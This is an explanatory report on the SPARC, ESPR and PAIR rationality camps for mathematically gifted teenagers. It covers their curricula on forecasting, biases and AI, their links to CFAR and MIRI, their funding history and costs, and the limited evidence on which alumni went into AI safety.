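The overconfident student would have done just as well by saying 50% every time. He was right as often as the calibrated student was with her 70% forecasts, but he scored 0.04 worse because he overstated his confidence. In general, if a person states probability *f* for events that happen with frequency *q*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The forecaster can reduce the first term only by finding better information, but can bring the second to zero by stating the true frequency. The score therefore rewards honesty, since exaggerating confidence or understating it makes the expected result worse.

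A student can be well calibrated without knowing a lot. Of the calibrated student's 20 forecasts, 16 came true, and her average score was 0.15. If she had said 80% every time, she would still have been perfectly calibrated, but her average would have been a slightly worse 0.16, because she would not have separated the safer predictions from the riskier ones.

Ten forecasts are also too few to judge a student's calibration. A perfectly calibrated student has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer of ten 90% forecasts right. A student whose 90% forecasts are right only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting nine or more right. Students can get much more practice in the Fermithon if they attach a confidence to each estimate, but ten days is still a short time to build a reliable record.

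Chen also learned to use expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. His example was trying a new activity, where what you give up is fixed and the benefit might be large. Suppose a club takes one afternoon to try and has a 1 in 10 chance of giving as much enjoyment as 20 good afternoons. Its expected value is two good afternoons, so it is worth trying. If the chance were 1 in 100, it wouldn't be, so students have to estimate the probability and not just imagine the benefit.

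### Biases, aversions and games

SPARC's class on cognitive biases covers common errors and ways to counteract them, but the camp warns students that they will never fully overcome their biases. Zhang put more weight on the culture than on the class. He told Davey that people at SPARC correct each other's biases "very explicitly" in ordinary conversation. This is a reasonable bet, since other people's bad arguments are much easier to notice than one's own, but it requires a group whose members can take correction.

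Both camps teach "statistical street fighting". At SPARC, this means using basic arithmetic to detect nonsense. ESPR's version covers how researchers can massage data to support very different stories without stating an outright falsehood, and how students can avoid doing this by accident. The class on the "dark arts" is about persuasion that works where reasoned argument would fail, with mundane examples such as a car salesman who insists that an offer ends today.

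Other classes apply the same analytical habits to the student's own behaviour. In "aversion factoring", students examine why they avoid something and then fix the cause. Chen gave the example of avoiding exercise. A student might find that she doesn't mind running but hates the cold or the changing room, problems which may be easy to solve. Chen also took a class on posture and one on expanding comfort zones, for which his group learned to climb trees. SPARC's class on "noticing" is a mindfulness practice, and ESPR's boggle walk has much the same purpose. On the walk, participants might ask why one flower has grown much larger than its neighbours, or how people worked out how to mass-produce chairs.

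Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, gives students terms for describing social problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In chicken, each wants the other to back down, but the result is worst if neither does. Chen said he had learned to recognise such games in real life, and gave high college tuition as an example of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their choice.

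The tuition example also shows how easy it is to use the word "equilibrium" without doing the analysis. A market can have several equilibria, some with high prices and some with low ones, so calling high tuition an equilibrium does not by itself explain it. An explanation would have to identify who the players are, what they want and why no college gains by cutting its price.

Chen borrowed another idea from computer science, which he described as buying O(n) returns for O(1) cost. An O(1) cost is fixed, while O(n) returns grow in proportion to use. Learning to touch-type is an example. Chen began to think about his own time this way and became more willing to spend money to save it.

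These classes are practical, but the camps' descriptions give little evidence that ten days of them have lasting effects. In March 2018, Chen added a note to his account warning that it had become much less accurate because both his views and the camp had changed since 2015.

### Social skills

Zhang thought that most of these students had little to gain from more mathematics. He asked what additional knowledge would do the most good, and his answer was usually something social. He said that many mathematically minded students are weak at social skills or at arguing productively with others. He therefore taught classes on social skills and on signalling (how people's behaviour conveys information about them), and sometimes led improvisation games.

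The instructors drew on their own regrets in deciding what to teach. Zhang said the students had the same blind spots that he and his colleagues had had at that age, and asked what would have made them "more complete and more human". SPARC still offers improvisation and a workshop that presents good negotiation as mainly cooperative. ESPR has sessions on communication.

Chen reported that he did not retain many of the social skills other students picked up. He thought each student absorbed whatever mattered most to them, which may be true but makes it hard to say what the camp teaches.

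### Mathematics and student projects

The technical classes cover subjects that most schools do not teach. SPARC's recent classes include topology, which studies the properties of shapes that stay the same under stretching and bending, and type theory, the kind of logic used by proof checkers such as Lean. A former trader at the finance firm Jane Street teaches a class on markets. ESPR's sessions include cryptography and information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty.

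SPARC also encourages students to start their own projects, partly to give them what it calls agency, a sense that they can act without waiting for a teacher's permission. According to its 2026 appeal, students in earlier years wrote software for a real-life version of a chase game from Minecraft, built a zip line to carry food between buildings, and gathered the materials for what SPARC calls the largest origami dragon in the world.

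At ESPR, students have organised lectures, Go tutorials and sessions of very fast language learning. One group persuaded Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, to give an online talk. The organisers have also brought in speakers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg.

SPARC reasons that a small success gives students the confidence to attempt something larger later. The projects give them practice in finding collaborators and finishing what they start, which contests do not. It is harder to establish whether the confidence lasts, and students who take on projects such as building a zip line may already have been unusually enterprising before they arrived.

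### Conversation outside class

The organisers consider other parts of the camps more valuable than the classes. According to Davey, SPARC's founders agreed that conversations after class often mattered more, and they built one-to-one meetings and group discussions into the programme. ESPR reports that its alumni consistently say the classes "aren't the point" and credit the other participants and the atmosphere. PAIR's former students have also described informal conversations and small group activities as a large part of the experience.

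In 2017 SPARC made half of its classes optional, at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. The classes stayed full. Davey says this was because students appreciated the culture. Full classes are a good sign, but the students had all chosen to apply to an academic camp and probably had few other things to do there.

If students are influenced mostly through conversation, the choice of staff and guests matters at least as much as the timetable. In 2018 Davey listed speakers from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Dropbox and Quora. By 2026 the guest speakers came from Anthropic, Stripe and the investment firm Citadel, among others. SPARC tells students that they can often meet its speakers in person. A student might therefore hear a great deal about AI at a camp with hardly any classes on it, or spend the evenings discussing finance or topology. Counting AI classes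 is informative, but it leaves out conversation, which the organisers themselves considered a stronger influence.

### AI risk at SPARC

Muehlhauser was relying on that influence from the start. In July 2012 he wrote that some students might become interested in Friendly AI "by osmosis", even though there were no classes on existential risk. This was a realistic hope, since the students would spend a week with people who thought about little else.

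Formal teaching on AI safety came after a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute. In the project summary, reproduced in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), Steinhardt proposed a summer programme that would emphasise AI, "cognitive debiasing" and choosing a high-impact career, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would focus on AI's effects on society.

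Christiano's slides, which mention the discussion of AI's effects and ethics as an addition "this year", probably come from January 2017. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a talk on education by Christiano on 5 January, in a workshop for the institute's grant recipients, and links to slides for it, so "this year" most likely means the 2016 camp. However, the title slide gives his affiliation as Berkeley, while the schedule gives it as OpenAI. He may therefore have reused slides from an earlier talk, in which case the change could date from 2015.

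In 2016 and 2017 together, SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Davey named six of them:

| Class | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Machine Learning | Jacob Steinhardt |
| Tensorflow | Jacob Steinhardt |
| Irresponsible Futurism | Paul Christiano |
| Effective Do-Gooding | Paul Christiano |
| Optimization | John Schulman |
| Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization | Michael Webb |

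Judging by the titles, much of this was probably ordinary technical teaching. Machine learning and optimisation are standard university subjects, and TensorFlow is Google's software for building neural networks. Kumar also lists SPARC course materials on inference in graphical models, a technique for calculating probabilities in a network of related variables. "Effective Do-Gooding" was presumably about effective altruism in general. Only Christiano's class on futurism and Webb's on the long term seem likely to have dealt mainly with what AI might lead to, and Davey did not describe the content of either.

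Just over ten classes in two summers is about five a year. If each lasted an hour, a student who attended them all would have spent about five of the camp's 30 class hours on AI and existential risk. If half of those classes were purely technical, two or three hours would have covered the risks and social effects of AI, close to the two classes that Steinhardt had proposed. So AI risk was a regular subject by then, but it took up perhaps a tenth of the teaching.

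Organisers described the camp's purpose differently to different audiences. In the grant proposal, they aimed to make AI safety research a primary consideration in students' career choices. In 2018, Davey wrote that the instructors did not push students towards AI, and Zhang said the same of effective altruism: "We expose them to good ideas". Both accounts could be true if the instructors presented AI safety as an important option and left the decision to the students. But organisers have reason to stress AI when they apply for AI safety money, and students' freedom when they discuss running a camp for teenagers. The class list is better evidence, and it shows a camp with a broad curriculum and a distinct interest in AI.

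By 2026, SPARC had dedicated AI safety classes. According to SPARC, the teachers have worked at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. SPARC also lists "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among the skills it emphasises, along with estimation, causal inference and agency. It does not say how many classes there are, so it is unclear whether AI safety's share of teaching time has grown since 2017.

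The teachers' backgrounds have changed more clearly. Steinhardt, Christiano and Schulman were AI researchers who taught at a summer camp as a sideline, while MATS and BlueDot exist to bring people into the field. SPARC says its current students are interested in consciousness, policy and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what neural networks compute internally. Some students now seem to arrive with interests that students in 2012 were supposed to pick up at camp.

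An applicant could still miss the AI safety classes. The appeal to donors mentions them, but the four sample classes in *Student life* are noticing, cognitive biases, superforecasting and statistical street fighting.

### AI at ESPR and PAIR

Davey described ESPR in 2018 as "explicitly focused on AI risk", which was almost certainly wrong as a description of its curriculum. *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!*, written by one of the camp's organisers that year, listed "exciting topics" such as Haskell (a programming language), decision theory, motivation and global health, and did not mention AI. Davey was interviewing the director of a different camp and mentioned ESPR only in passing. The remark may reflect what someone at SPARC hoped ESPR would become, or how they explained it to a funder concerned with AI.

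AI safety did appear in ESPR's advertising a few years later. *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, which probably dates from 2022, lists it among the camp's subjects, along with game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, communication and cognitive science. In 2023, the year PAIR began, *Apply now to rationality camps* used almost the same list for ESPR but replaced "AI safety" with "AI". The organisers may have preferred a broader word, or they may have decided that students particularly interested in AI should go to the new camp. ESPR's current FAQ still includes AI as one of six example subjects, but the example day has no class on it.

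PAIR teaches far more about AI, but safety is a small part of its programme. According to PAIR's *Curriculum*, students learn how current AI systems work, study mathematical theories of the human mind and compare the two. They begin with information theory, optimisation and Bayesian reasoning, then move on to systems such as GPTs and the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. A class on "loss landscapes" teaches students to picture every possible setting of a network as a point on a map, with the network's error as the height of the ground, so that training becomes a search for low ground.

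To explain human minds, PAIR teaches predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. This resembles how language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Students test some of the theories they are taught against experiments and their own experience, and former students have described the program as a blend of AI, mathematics and introspection.

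The curriculum also covers "some of the ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and humans. PAIR's stated goal, however, is for its alumni to think independently about AI, understand current research and come up with their own research ideas. Those abilities are as useful for making AI systems more capable as for alignment research.

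## Who runs and pays for the camps, and how close are they to CFAR and MIRI?

SPARC and FABRIC are separate nonprofits, and neither CFAR nor MIRI runs either of them today. CFAR was SPARC's legal home for about a decade and organised the European camp in its first years. MIRI helped sponsor the first SPARC, but was later connected to the camps mostly through CFAR and people who had worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy recommended almost $10 million for the camps between 2016 and 2024 and then withdrew. Trading firms and a funder of mathematics education have since become important sponsors.

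### Legal ties

MIRI's only formal role was co-sponsoring the first SPARC in 2012. CFAR reported in its 2013 tax return that it had run a week-long summer programme for mathematically gifted high school students. It gave a combined cost of $458,470 for the camp and CFAR's workshops and research.

By 2016 Open Philanthropy was calling CFAR the camp's fiscal sponsor. Both descriptions can be right, because a sponsored project normally counts as part of its sponsor for tax purposes. CFAR held the money, and most of the people who ran SPARC were volunteers. The camp had no full-time staff, and only one of its five main organisers, Anna Salamon, drew a salary, for a job that consisted mainly of CFAR work.

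CFAR had more control over the European camp at first. It ran EuroSPARC itself and received the 2017 grant for ESPR. Since the move to Prague, a Czech association has handled the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives its name as FABRIC Labs, z.s. Czech registered associations use the suffix "z.s."

SPARC has had its own corporation since July 2024. Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality*, a page of data from the corporation's first tax return, lists Yan Zhang as president, Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi as director and Xun David Yu as treasurer, all unpaid. SPARC now has its own charitable status and no longer needs a sponsor, but CFAR's *Sponsored Projects* page still included it in November 2025. CFAR may not have updated the page, or may still have held some of the money it had received for the camp.

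### The founders and directors

The five organisers Open Philanthropy listed in 2016 also founded SPARC. The table gives their positions that year and their main work since.

| Founder | Post in 2016 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | SPARC programme manager; doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley | Researcher at OpenAI; founder of the Alignment Research Center; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
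| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student in AI at Stanford | Professor of statistics at Berkeley; co-founder of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems |
| Andrew Critch | Cofounder of CFAR and its curriculum consultant; research fellow at MIRI | Researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Anna Salamon | Cofounder and executive director of CFAR | President of CFAR |
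| Yan Zhang | Curriculum consultant at CFAR; visiting assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley | Director of SPARC; professor of mathematics at San Jose State University |

Three of the five had posts at CFAR, and Critch also had one at MIRI. According to CFAR, Salamon left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk and on building a community around rationality, first with MIRI and then with CFAR. Christiano had a looser connection to MIRI, having helped develop its probabilistic logic.

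*A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), Open Philanthropy's notes of a discussion about risks from advanced AI, identifies Steinhardt as the organization's science adviser. The other participant was Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy research analyst who had argued in 2012 for recruiting through SPARC. Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to the camp nine months after the conversation.

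A different employee, Nick Beckstead, discussed that grant with SPARC's staff. But Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its high opinion of the instructors, and partly on Steinhardt's account of what the camp could not otherwise afford. In its write-up, it mentioned his Stanford post but not his advisory one, which may have ended by then. The overlap isn't surprising in a small field where most people knew each other, but it means that the funder's high opinion of the instructors did not come from an outsider.

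Jan Kulveit has directed ESPR since 2019, and the camp also lists him as an instructor. He leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague and was previously a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. ESPR's camp lead, Gavin Leech, has a doctorate in AI and runs the research consultancy Arb.

Several of ESPR's other instructors work on AI, including Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Others work outside AI, including a former risk manager for NASA's Mars sample return and a postdoctoral mathematician who used to organise mathematics and art camps.

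SPARC's staff is similarly mixed. In 2026 it included employees of MATS, Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models) and the trading firm Hudson River Trading, along with graduate students in biostatistics and political science.

### Stated aims

CFAR and the camps describe their teaching in similar terms. CFAR says it sponsors projects that further its mission, and that SPARC helps talented high school students develop quantitative skills and "apply them to the world". SPARC used nearly the same phrase in the mission statement on its tax return. ESPR defines applied rationality as "how to work things out and make good decisions", which could also describe a CFAR workshop.

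They differ more over AI. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that CFAR was particularly interested in increasing the supply of talented people for work on AI risk. Zhang gave a broader aim in the 2018 interview that Kumar reproduces. He said SPARC's official position was to make students future leaders in their communities, "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law", and he hoped these leaders would become allies across their fields. MIRI's 2012 aim of finding researchers for its own mathematics does not appear in any of the camps' current descriptions of themselves.

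CFAR also had a more direct way to recruit for MIRI. In 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates to 7–26 July, and SPARC began nine days later. Open Philanthropy understood that the fellows programme had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. CFAR therefore did not need a camp for teenagers to fill MIRI's vacancies, so SPARC's value to this circle must have been in the longer term or in other fields.

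### Ties that remain in 2026

The strongest remaining tie is between the two camps. Zhang is a senior adviser to ESPR, which calls SPARC its sister camp. Damon Sasi, a family therapist who teaches at ESPR, is almost certainly the Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi on SPARC's board. FABRIC and SPARC also share WARP.

The link with CFAR has weakened. Elizabeth Garret, an instructor on ESPR's staff list, used to teach, develop courses and manage projects at CFAR. Nobody on the staff list gives MIRI as a current or former employer, although one of them, Mihaly Barasz, worked with Christiano on the probabilistic logic in 2012.

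FABRIC and MIRI share a donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications for him, recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, $706,000 for Kulveit's research group and $1,607,000 for MIRI. A panel of six evaluators, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, made the whole FABRIC recommendation. The fund did not publish how each panellist judged FABRIC. MIRI's leaders therefore had some say over money for the camps, but the amount was small and Tallinn could adjust the recommendation.

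### The grants

The Future of Life Institute was an early backer. Its 2015 grant list, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, includes $88,050 for SPARC under Steinhardt's name and a separate $111,757 for Salamon to teach rationality skills to AI researchers. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the programme, so Open Philanthropy may have funded SPARC indirectly before making its first direct grant to the camp.

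Much of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures publishes its own records of many of the grants, and the table combines these with the records of Open Philanthropy and the other funders. CFAR received the money for SPARC until 2022 and for the European camp in 2016 and 2017.

| Date | Funder | Camp | Amount | Stated reason or use |
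|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | SPARC | $88,050 over three years | Thoughtful, safety-conscious AI researchers |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $304,000 over two years | Awareness of effective altruism and AI risk |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | EuroSPARC | $120,000 | A European pilot of SPARC |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | $340,000 over two years | Directing students to high-impact problems |
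| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $560,000 over two years | Awareness of effective altruism |
| About 2019 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | $510,000 over two years | A larger community working on global catastrophic risks |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | $4,715,000 | The same, with a residency for alumni in London |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $700,000 over two years | Projects related to effective altruism and longtermism |
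| 2023 or 2024 | Open Philanthropy | FABRIC | $500,000 over two years | Free camps for discussing rationality |
| 2023 or 2024 | Open Philanthropy | FABRIC | $1,436,000 over two years | General support for camps |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $180,000 | "Exit grant" for operations |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy (2024) | FABRIC | $582,000 | "Exit grant" for about one year |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | FABRIC | $85,000 | General support |
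| By 2026 | Carina Initiatives, according to ESPR | FABRIC | Not published | Keeping the camps free |
| By 2026 | Trading firms, according to SPARC | SPARC | $120,000 | None given |

Three of the dates are estimates. The $510,000 grant probably dates from about 2019, because it followed the two-year grant of May 2017 and came soon after ESPR left CFAR. The two undated grants to FABRIC probably date from 2023 or later, because the team adopted that name in 2023. One of them is probably the February 2024 support that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it made its exit grant.

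Open Philanthropy's grants in the table add up to about $9.95 million, with $8.2 million going to the European team and $1.74 million to SPARC. Nearly half of the total came in a single grant of $4,715,000, which Good Ventures dates to May 2022. The EA Forum wiki entry *European Summer Program on Rationality* puts ESPR's funding from Open Philanthropy at $510,000 as of July 2022, but it leaves out that grant and the $460,000 that had gone to the European camp through CFAR. The correct total by that date was about $5.7 million.

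The camps also mattered to CFAR's finances. Open Philanthropy's seven grants to CFAR total $4.3 million, of which about $2 million (47%) was for SPARC, EuroSPARC and ESPR.

### Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2016

The write-up of the first SPARC grant is the fullest explanation any funder has given. SPARC's staff reviewed it before publication, which might have softened the criticism but probably didn't change the main argument.

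Open Philanthropy expected the camp to widen the horizons of students with extremely high potential. It was especially interested in whether they would become more aware of effective altruism and the issues its members care about, including AI risk. It thought that interest in effective altruism would lead some of the most mathematically talented young Americans to "causes we are likely to support". This aim was broader than MIRI's, since a student who ended up in biosecurity or farm animal welfare, which Open Philanthropy also supports, would have counted as a success too.

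It acknowledged that it could not easily assess SPARC's impact, because the camp was young and its students were still at school. It relied on its opinion of the instructors, some of whom were strongly interested in effective altruism, and on conversations with people who knew the camp. It also considered the students' backgrounds, which showed that SPARC could attract exceptional people but could not show that ten days or two weeks at the camp changed what those people did.

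Another, more practical argument was that Christiano, Steinhardt and others were spending time on logistics that Open Philanthropy wanted them to spend on other work, some of which it considered important. The grant, $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017, would pay for half of a full-time logistics manager, with CFAR paying the other half. It would also cover travel and events for alumni, and let SPARC, which had no reserve, save its corporate donations to build one. The argument about saving time would hold even if the camp had no effect on its students, provided that the organisers used the extra time well.

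Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the new manager would work for CFAR, whose ability to manage people it doubted. When it gave CFAR $1,035,000 in the same year, it wrote more bluntly that CFAR's management and operations were below the standards it normally expected of grantees, with only limited improvement over two years. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals, thought CFAR had already drawn talented people into work on AI risk, and hoped more money would help fix the problems. The grant included $120,000 for EuroSPARC, and the pilot would probably not have gone ahead that summer without that money.

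Open Philanthropy reported in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement, and gave it another $1 million.

Open Philanthropy was less sure about recruiting for MIRI. When it decided on the larger 2016 grant, it guessed that finding new researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had finished an evaluation of MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still very uncertain. So the camps' largest funder was supporting them while doubting the value of the kind of recruitment Muehlhauser had wanted from SPARC.

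Open Philanthropy's plan for checking the results of its grant to SPARC was oddly narrow. It listed five questions to ask SPARC later, all about the logistics manager, the manager's effect on the camp's work, or corporate fundraising. None was about whether students had become interested in effective altruism or AI risk, which was the main hope behind the grant. For CFAR's adult workshops, Open Philanthropy did plan to ask how many alumni had changed their plans and which changes were the most significant. Teenagers take longer to choose careers, which may be why it didn't ask the same of SPARC after two years.

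### Later reasons and the end of the grants

The stated reasons for the grants became less specific about AI. Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017) expressed the hope that ESPR would direct students to problems Open Philanthropy considered high-impact. The 2018 renewal for SPARC repeated the 2016 sentence about awareness of effective altruism but dropped the words about AI. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022) described the aim as encouraging projects and ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority.

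Some of the wording in the grant descriptions may have changed after the grants were made. Good Ventures places the large ESPR grant of May 2022 under "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's description of the same grant refers to the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. One of them evidently revised the description, most likely when Open Philanthropy renamed this area of its work. Open Philanthropy's website is therefore weak evidence of how it justified a grant at the time, at least where the only reason it gives is the name of a focus area.

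Open Philanthropy did not explain why it ended its support in 2024. In the middle of that year, Good Ventures decided to leave several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. The decision to stop funding the camps may have been part of that withdrawal, or it could equally have been a separate judgement about the camps. Neither SPARC nor ESPR names Open Philanthropy as a current funder.

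### Who pays now

ESPR says a "generous grant" from Carina Initiatives keeps FABRIC's programmes free for students from all over the world. Carina is a slightly surprising sponsor for camps in Europe and Asia, because it describes its purpose as building a better system for mathematical talent in the United States. It wants more children from more communities to reach the frontiers of science and technology, and its statement of purpose doesn't mention AI risk. The camps can appeal to such a funder as good mathematics education, whatever their effect on AI safety.

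Tallinn's support is much smaller and mostly conditional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $85,000, of which $75,000 was a pledge to match donations from others and $10,000 was an earlier grant with no matching condition. The fund introduced such pledges partly to make organisations less dependent on a few donors, and it evaluated applicants more favourably if they accepted them.

SPARC now depends heavily on money from trading firms. In its 2026 appeal on Manifund, it reported $120,000 from "quant sponsors", firms that trade with mathematical models. That is more than the low end of its own estimate of the camp's cost and 80% of the high end. In 2016 it had expected only tens of thousands of dollars a year from companies. SPARC said in the 2026 appeal that it would like to avoid having these firms as its only sponsors, and asked donors for money for student projects during and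 after the camp. In earlier years it helped students run mathematics competitions and retreats, and helped poorer and international alumni apply to American colleges.

SPARC does not name the firms or say what they get in return. The most likely benefit is recruitment, since trading firms compete for people who are good at contest mathematics. Some of the camp's teachers, guest speakers and staff come from the industry, and a firm could gain a lot from their contact with students without any formal agreement.

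If so, the sponsors and the camp's original backers want some of the same people for different purposes, the competition Muehlhauser feared in 2012. SPARC now introduces students to people from both trading and AI safety in the same ten days, and the trading industry pays most of the bill. SPARC wants other sponsors, which suggests that it sees some risk in this arrangement, though it may only be worried about relying on one industry's profits.

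### Cost per student

SPARC estimates that an 11-day camp for about 30 students costs $100,000 to $150,000. That is about $3,300 to $5,000 per student, or $300 to $450 per student per day.

The 2015 camp cost less. SPARC's budget that year was about $90,000, and the camp ran for 13 days, from 4 to 16 August. It isn't certain how many students attended that summer, but the usual intake is 30 to 35, according to the interview in Kumar. The table compares the two camps with early grants for the European one.

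| Camp | Budget or grant | Students | Days | Per student | Per student per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC 2015 | $90,000 | 30–35 | 13 | $2,570–$3,000 | $198–$231 |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | 20 | 8 | $6,000 | $750 |
| ESPR, first two years | $340,000 | 40 a year | 14 | $4,250 | $304 |
| SPARC 2026, low estimate | $100,000 | 30 | 11 | $3,333 | $303 |
| SPARC 2026, high estimate | $150,000 | 30 | 11 | $5,000 | $455 |

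American consumer prices rose by roughly 40% between 2015 and 2026, so the 2015 budget would be about $125,000 today, in the middle of SPARC's current range. Adjusted for inflation, the camp costs about as much as it did in 2015, but it is two days shorter, so each day costs more.

The European figures use planned student numbers, and the grants may not match what the camps spent. EuroSPARC looks especially expensive because its grant paid 10 instructors for their time, including preparation, and left a margin for unexpected costs or CFAR's general expenses. SPARC's instructors were volunteers in 2016. If its staff still work for little or nothing, the budget leaves out the value of the ten days that each of them could have spent on research or paid work.

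Funders also paid for more than running the camp. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant gave SPARC $350,000 a year, more than twice the highest current estimate of what one summer costs. The camp may have been more expensive then, or much of the money may have gone to staff, alumni and reserves, as in 2016. A donor estimating the cost of influencing one student would have to count that spending too, but SPARC has not published a breakdown of it.

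## Which former students went into AI safety?

Some former students probably work on AI safety, but SPARC's home page and 2026 appeal, ESPR's FAQ, and the staff lists of ESPR and PAIR do not identify any. That includes agent foundations, the branch for which MIRI originally wanted recruits. Former students in the field may have mentioned a camp in a personal biography or an interview, but donors and parents cannot learn from these pages how many there are.

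### Three former students on record

Stag Lynn attended the first European camp in 2016 and was on its staff from 2017 to 2021, according to ESPR, which still lists him as an instructor. He is an independent researcher on human behaviour, and his biography doesn't mention AI.

Ofer Grossman also went from student to staff, at SPARC. Davey did not say when he attended or what he did for the rest of the year.

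Evan Chen, who followed the same path at SPARC between 2013 and 2015, teaches and writes about olympiad mathematics.

All three came back to work at a camp, and their attendance is on record partly because they have staff biographies. A student who went home and later joined an AI company or a bank would not have one. These three are therefore a poor guide to what other students did, and the only career path they clearly illustrate is from student to camp staff.

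### Staff who work on AI safety

People can easily mistake the camps' instructors for former students. The ESPR and PAIR staff lists name 17 people between them, not counting ESPR's adviser, Yan Zhang. At least four of them work on alignment or interpretability, or help run research programmes meant to make AI beneficial: Jan Kulveit, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Neel Nanda and Anna Gajdová. Lynn is the only one of the 17 whose biography says he was a student at one of the camps.

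The biographies on PAIR's staff page describe other routes into the field. Gavenčiak worked on algorithms, complexity theory and genomics before he focused on AI, and is now in Kulveit's research group. Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, then did interpretability research, both at Anthropic and independently, before he joined Google DeepMind. Gajdová also studied mathematics, then moved towards complex systems. She helped run a summer research fellowship on the parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems.

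As far as these accounts show, all three turned to AI at university or later. That fits the argument for recruiting mathematicians once they are old enough to do research, but three people whom the camps chose as teachers are not a fair sample. Their biographies are also only a paragraph long, so someone who had attended a camp at 17 might not mention it.

The SPARC staff members who work at MATS and Goodfire may also be former SPARC students, but the appeal to donors doesn't name them or give their history with the camp.

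### Start-ups, trading firms and universities

The best-documented company founded by former students is AlphaSheets, which made a collaborative, programmable spreadsheet for finance, meant to reduce errors. Davey reported in 2018 that "a few AI-oriented alumni" had recently founded it, but did not name them. Other former students and people in Silicon Valley were running a "hacker house", a shared home for people working on software projects.

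Davey chose these examples for an article about the Future of Life Institute's AI safety grants, including one to SPARC. A former student doing safety research would have suited the article much better than a finance start-up, so Davey probably didn't know of a good example. But it was early to look for one, since someone who attended the first SPARC at 17 was only 23 in 2018 and might have just started a doctorate. The AlphaSheets founders show that students can be interested in AI and still build something unrelated to its safety.

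SPARC now makes larger claims about its alumni. On its home page, it says they have become "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies". In its appeal for donations on Manifund, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, it says they have founded such companies and published "notable research". Neither page gives a name, a number or a field. SPARC uses the home page to attract applicants and the appeal to attract donors, so it would likely feature its most successful alumni in both. The claims may well be true, but a few exceptional people out of several hundred would be enough to make them true.

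ESPR makes more modest claims about FABRIC's alumni. It says they "get up to many things" and lists composing music, founding start-ups, researching AI, and writing science fiction and new theorems. "Researching AI" could equally mean working on alignment or making models more capable, and the latter worried one of SPARC's critics in 2012. None of the camps' descriptions separates the two.

Trading firms would be an unsurprising destination, given their ties to SPARC, but the camp does not identify any former student who joined one.

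The evidence about universities is slightly better. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a resource page for prospective students from Homerton College, Cambridge, says that several current Cambridge students attended the camp and recommend it. This is useful because it comes from outside the camps, although the students who recommended ESPR had presumably enjoyed it. The page does not cover their later careers.

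Many first-hand accounts were written too early to show what career the writer went into. The former student who recommended SPARC in *SPARC applications are now live*, for example, had been there only the year before. Former students are most likely to write about a camp while they remember it well and know people young enough to apply, which is usually years before they have a career.

### Why a list of names cannot give a rate

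SPARC has had about 450 places since 2012, and FABRIC has almost 400 alumni. Even with a complete list of the former students who work on AI safety, it would be hard to calculate what share go into the field, because many of the others are too young to have chosen a career.

Suppose that students attend SPARC at 17 on average. Those who came in 2021 or earlier had reached about 22 by 2026, old enough to have finished a first degree. They account for ten of the 15 editions, or roughly 300 places. Those who came by 2016 had reached 27, when many people finish a doctorate, and they account for only about 150. If six former SPARC students worked on AI safety, the rate would be 1.3% of all places, 2% of the places held by people of graduate age, or 4% of those held by people old enough to have a doctorate. (All six would have to belong to the oldest group for the last figure to be right.)

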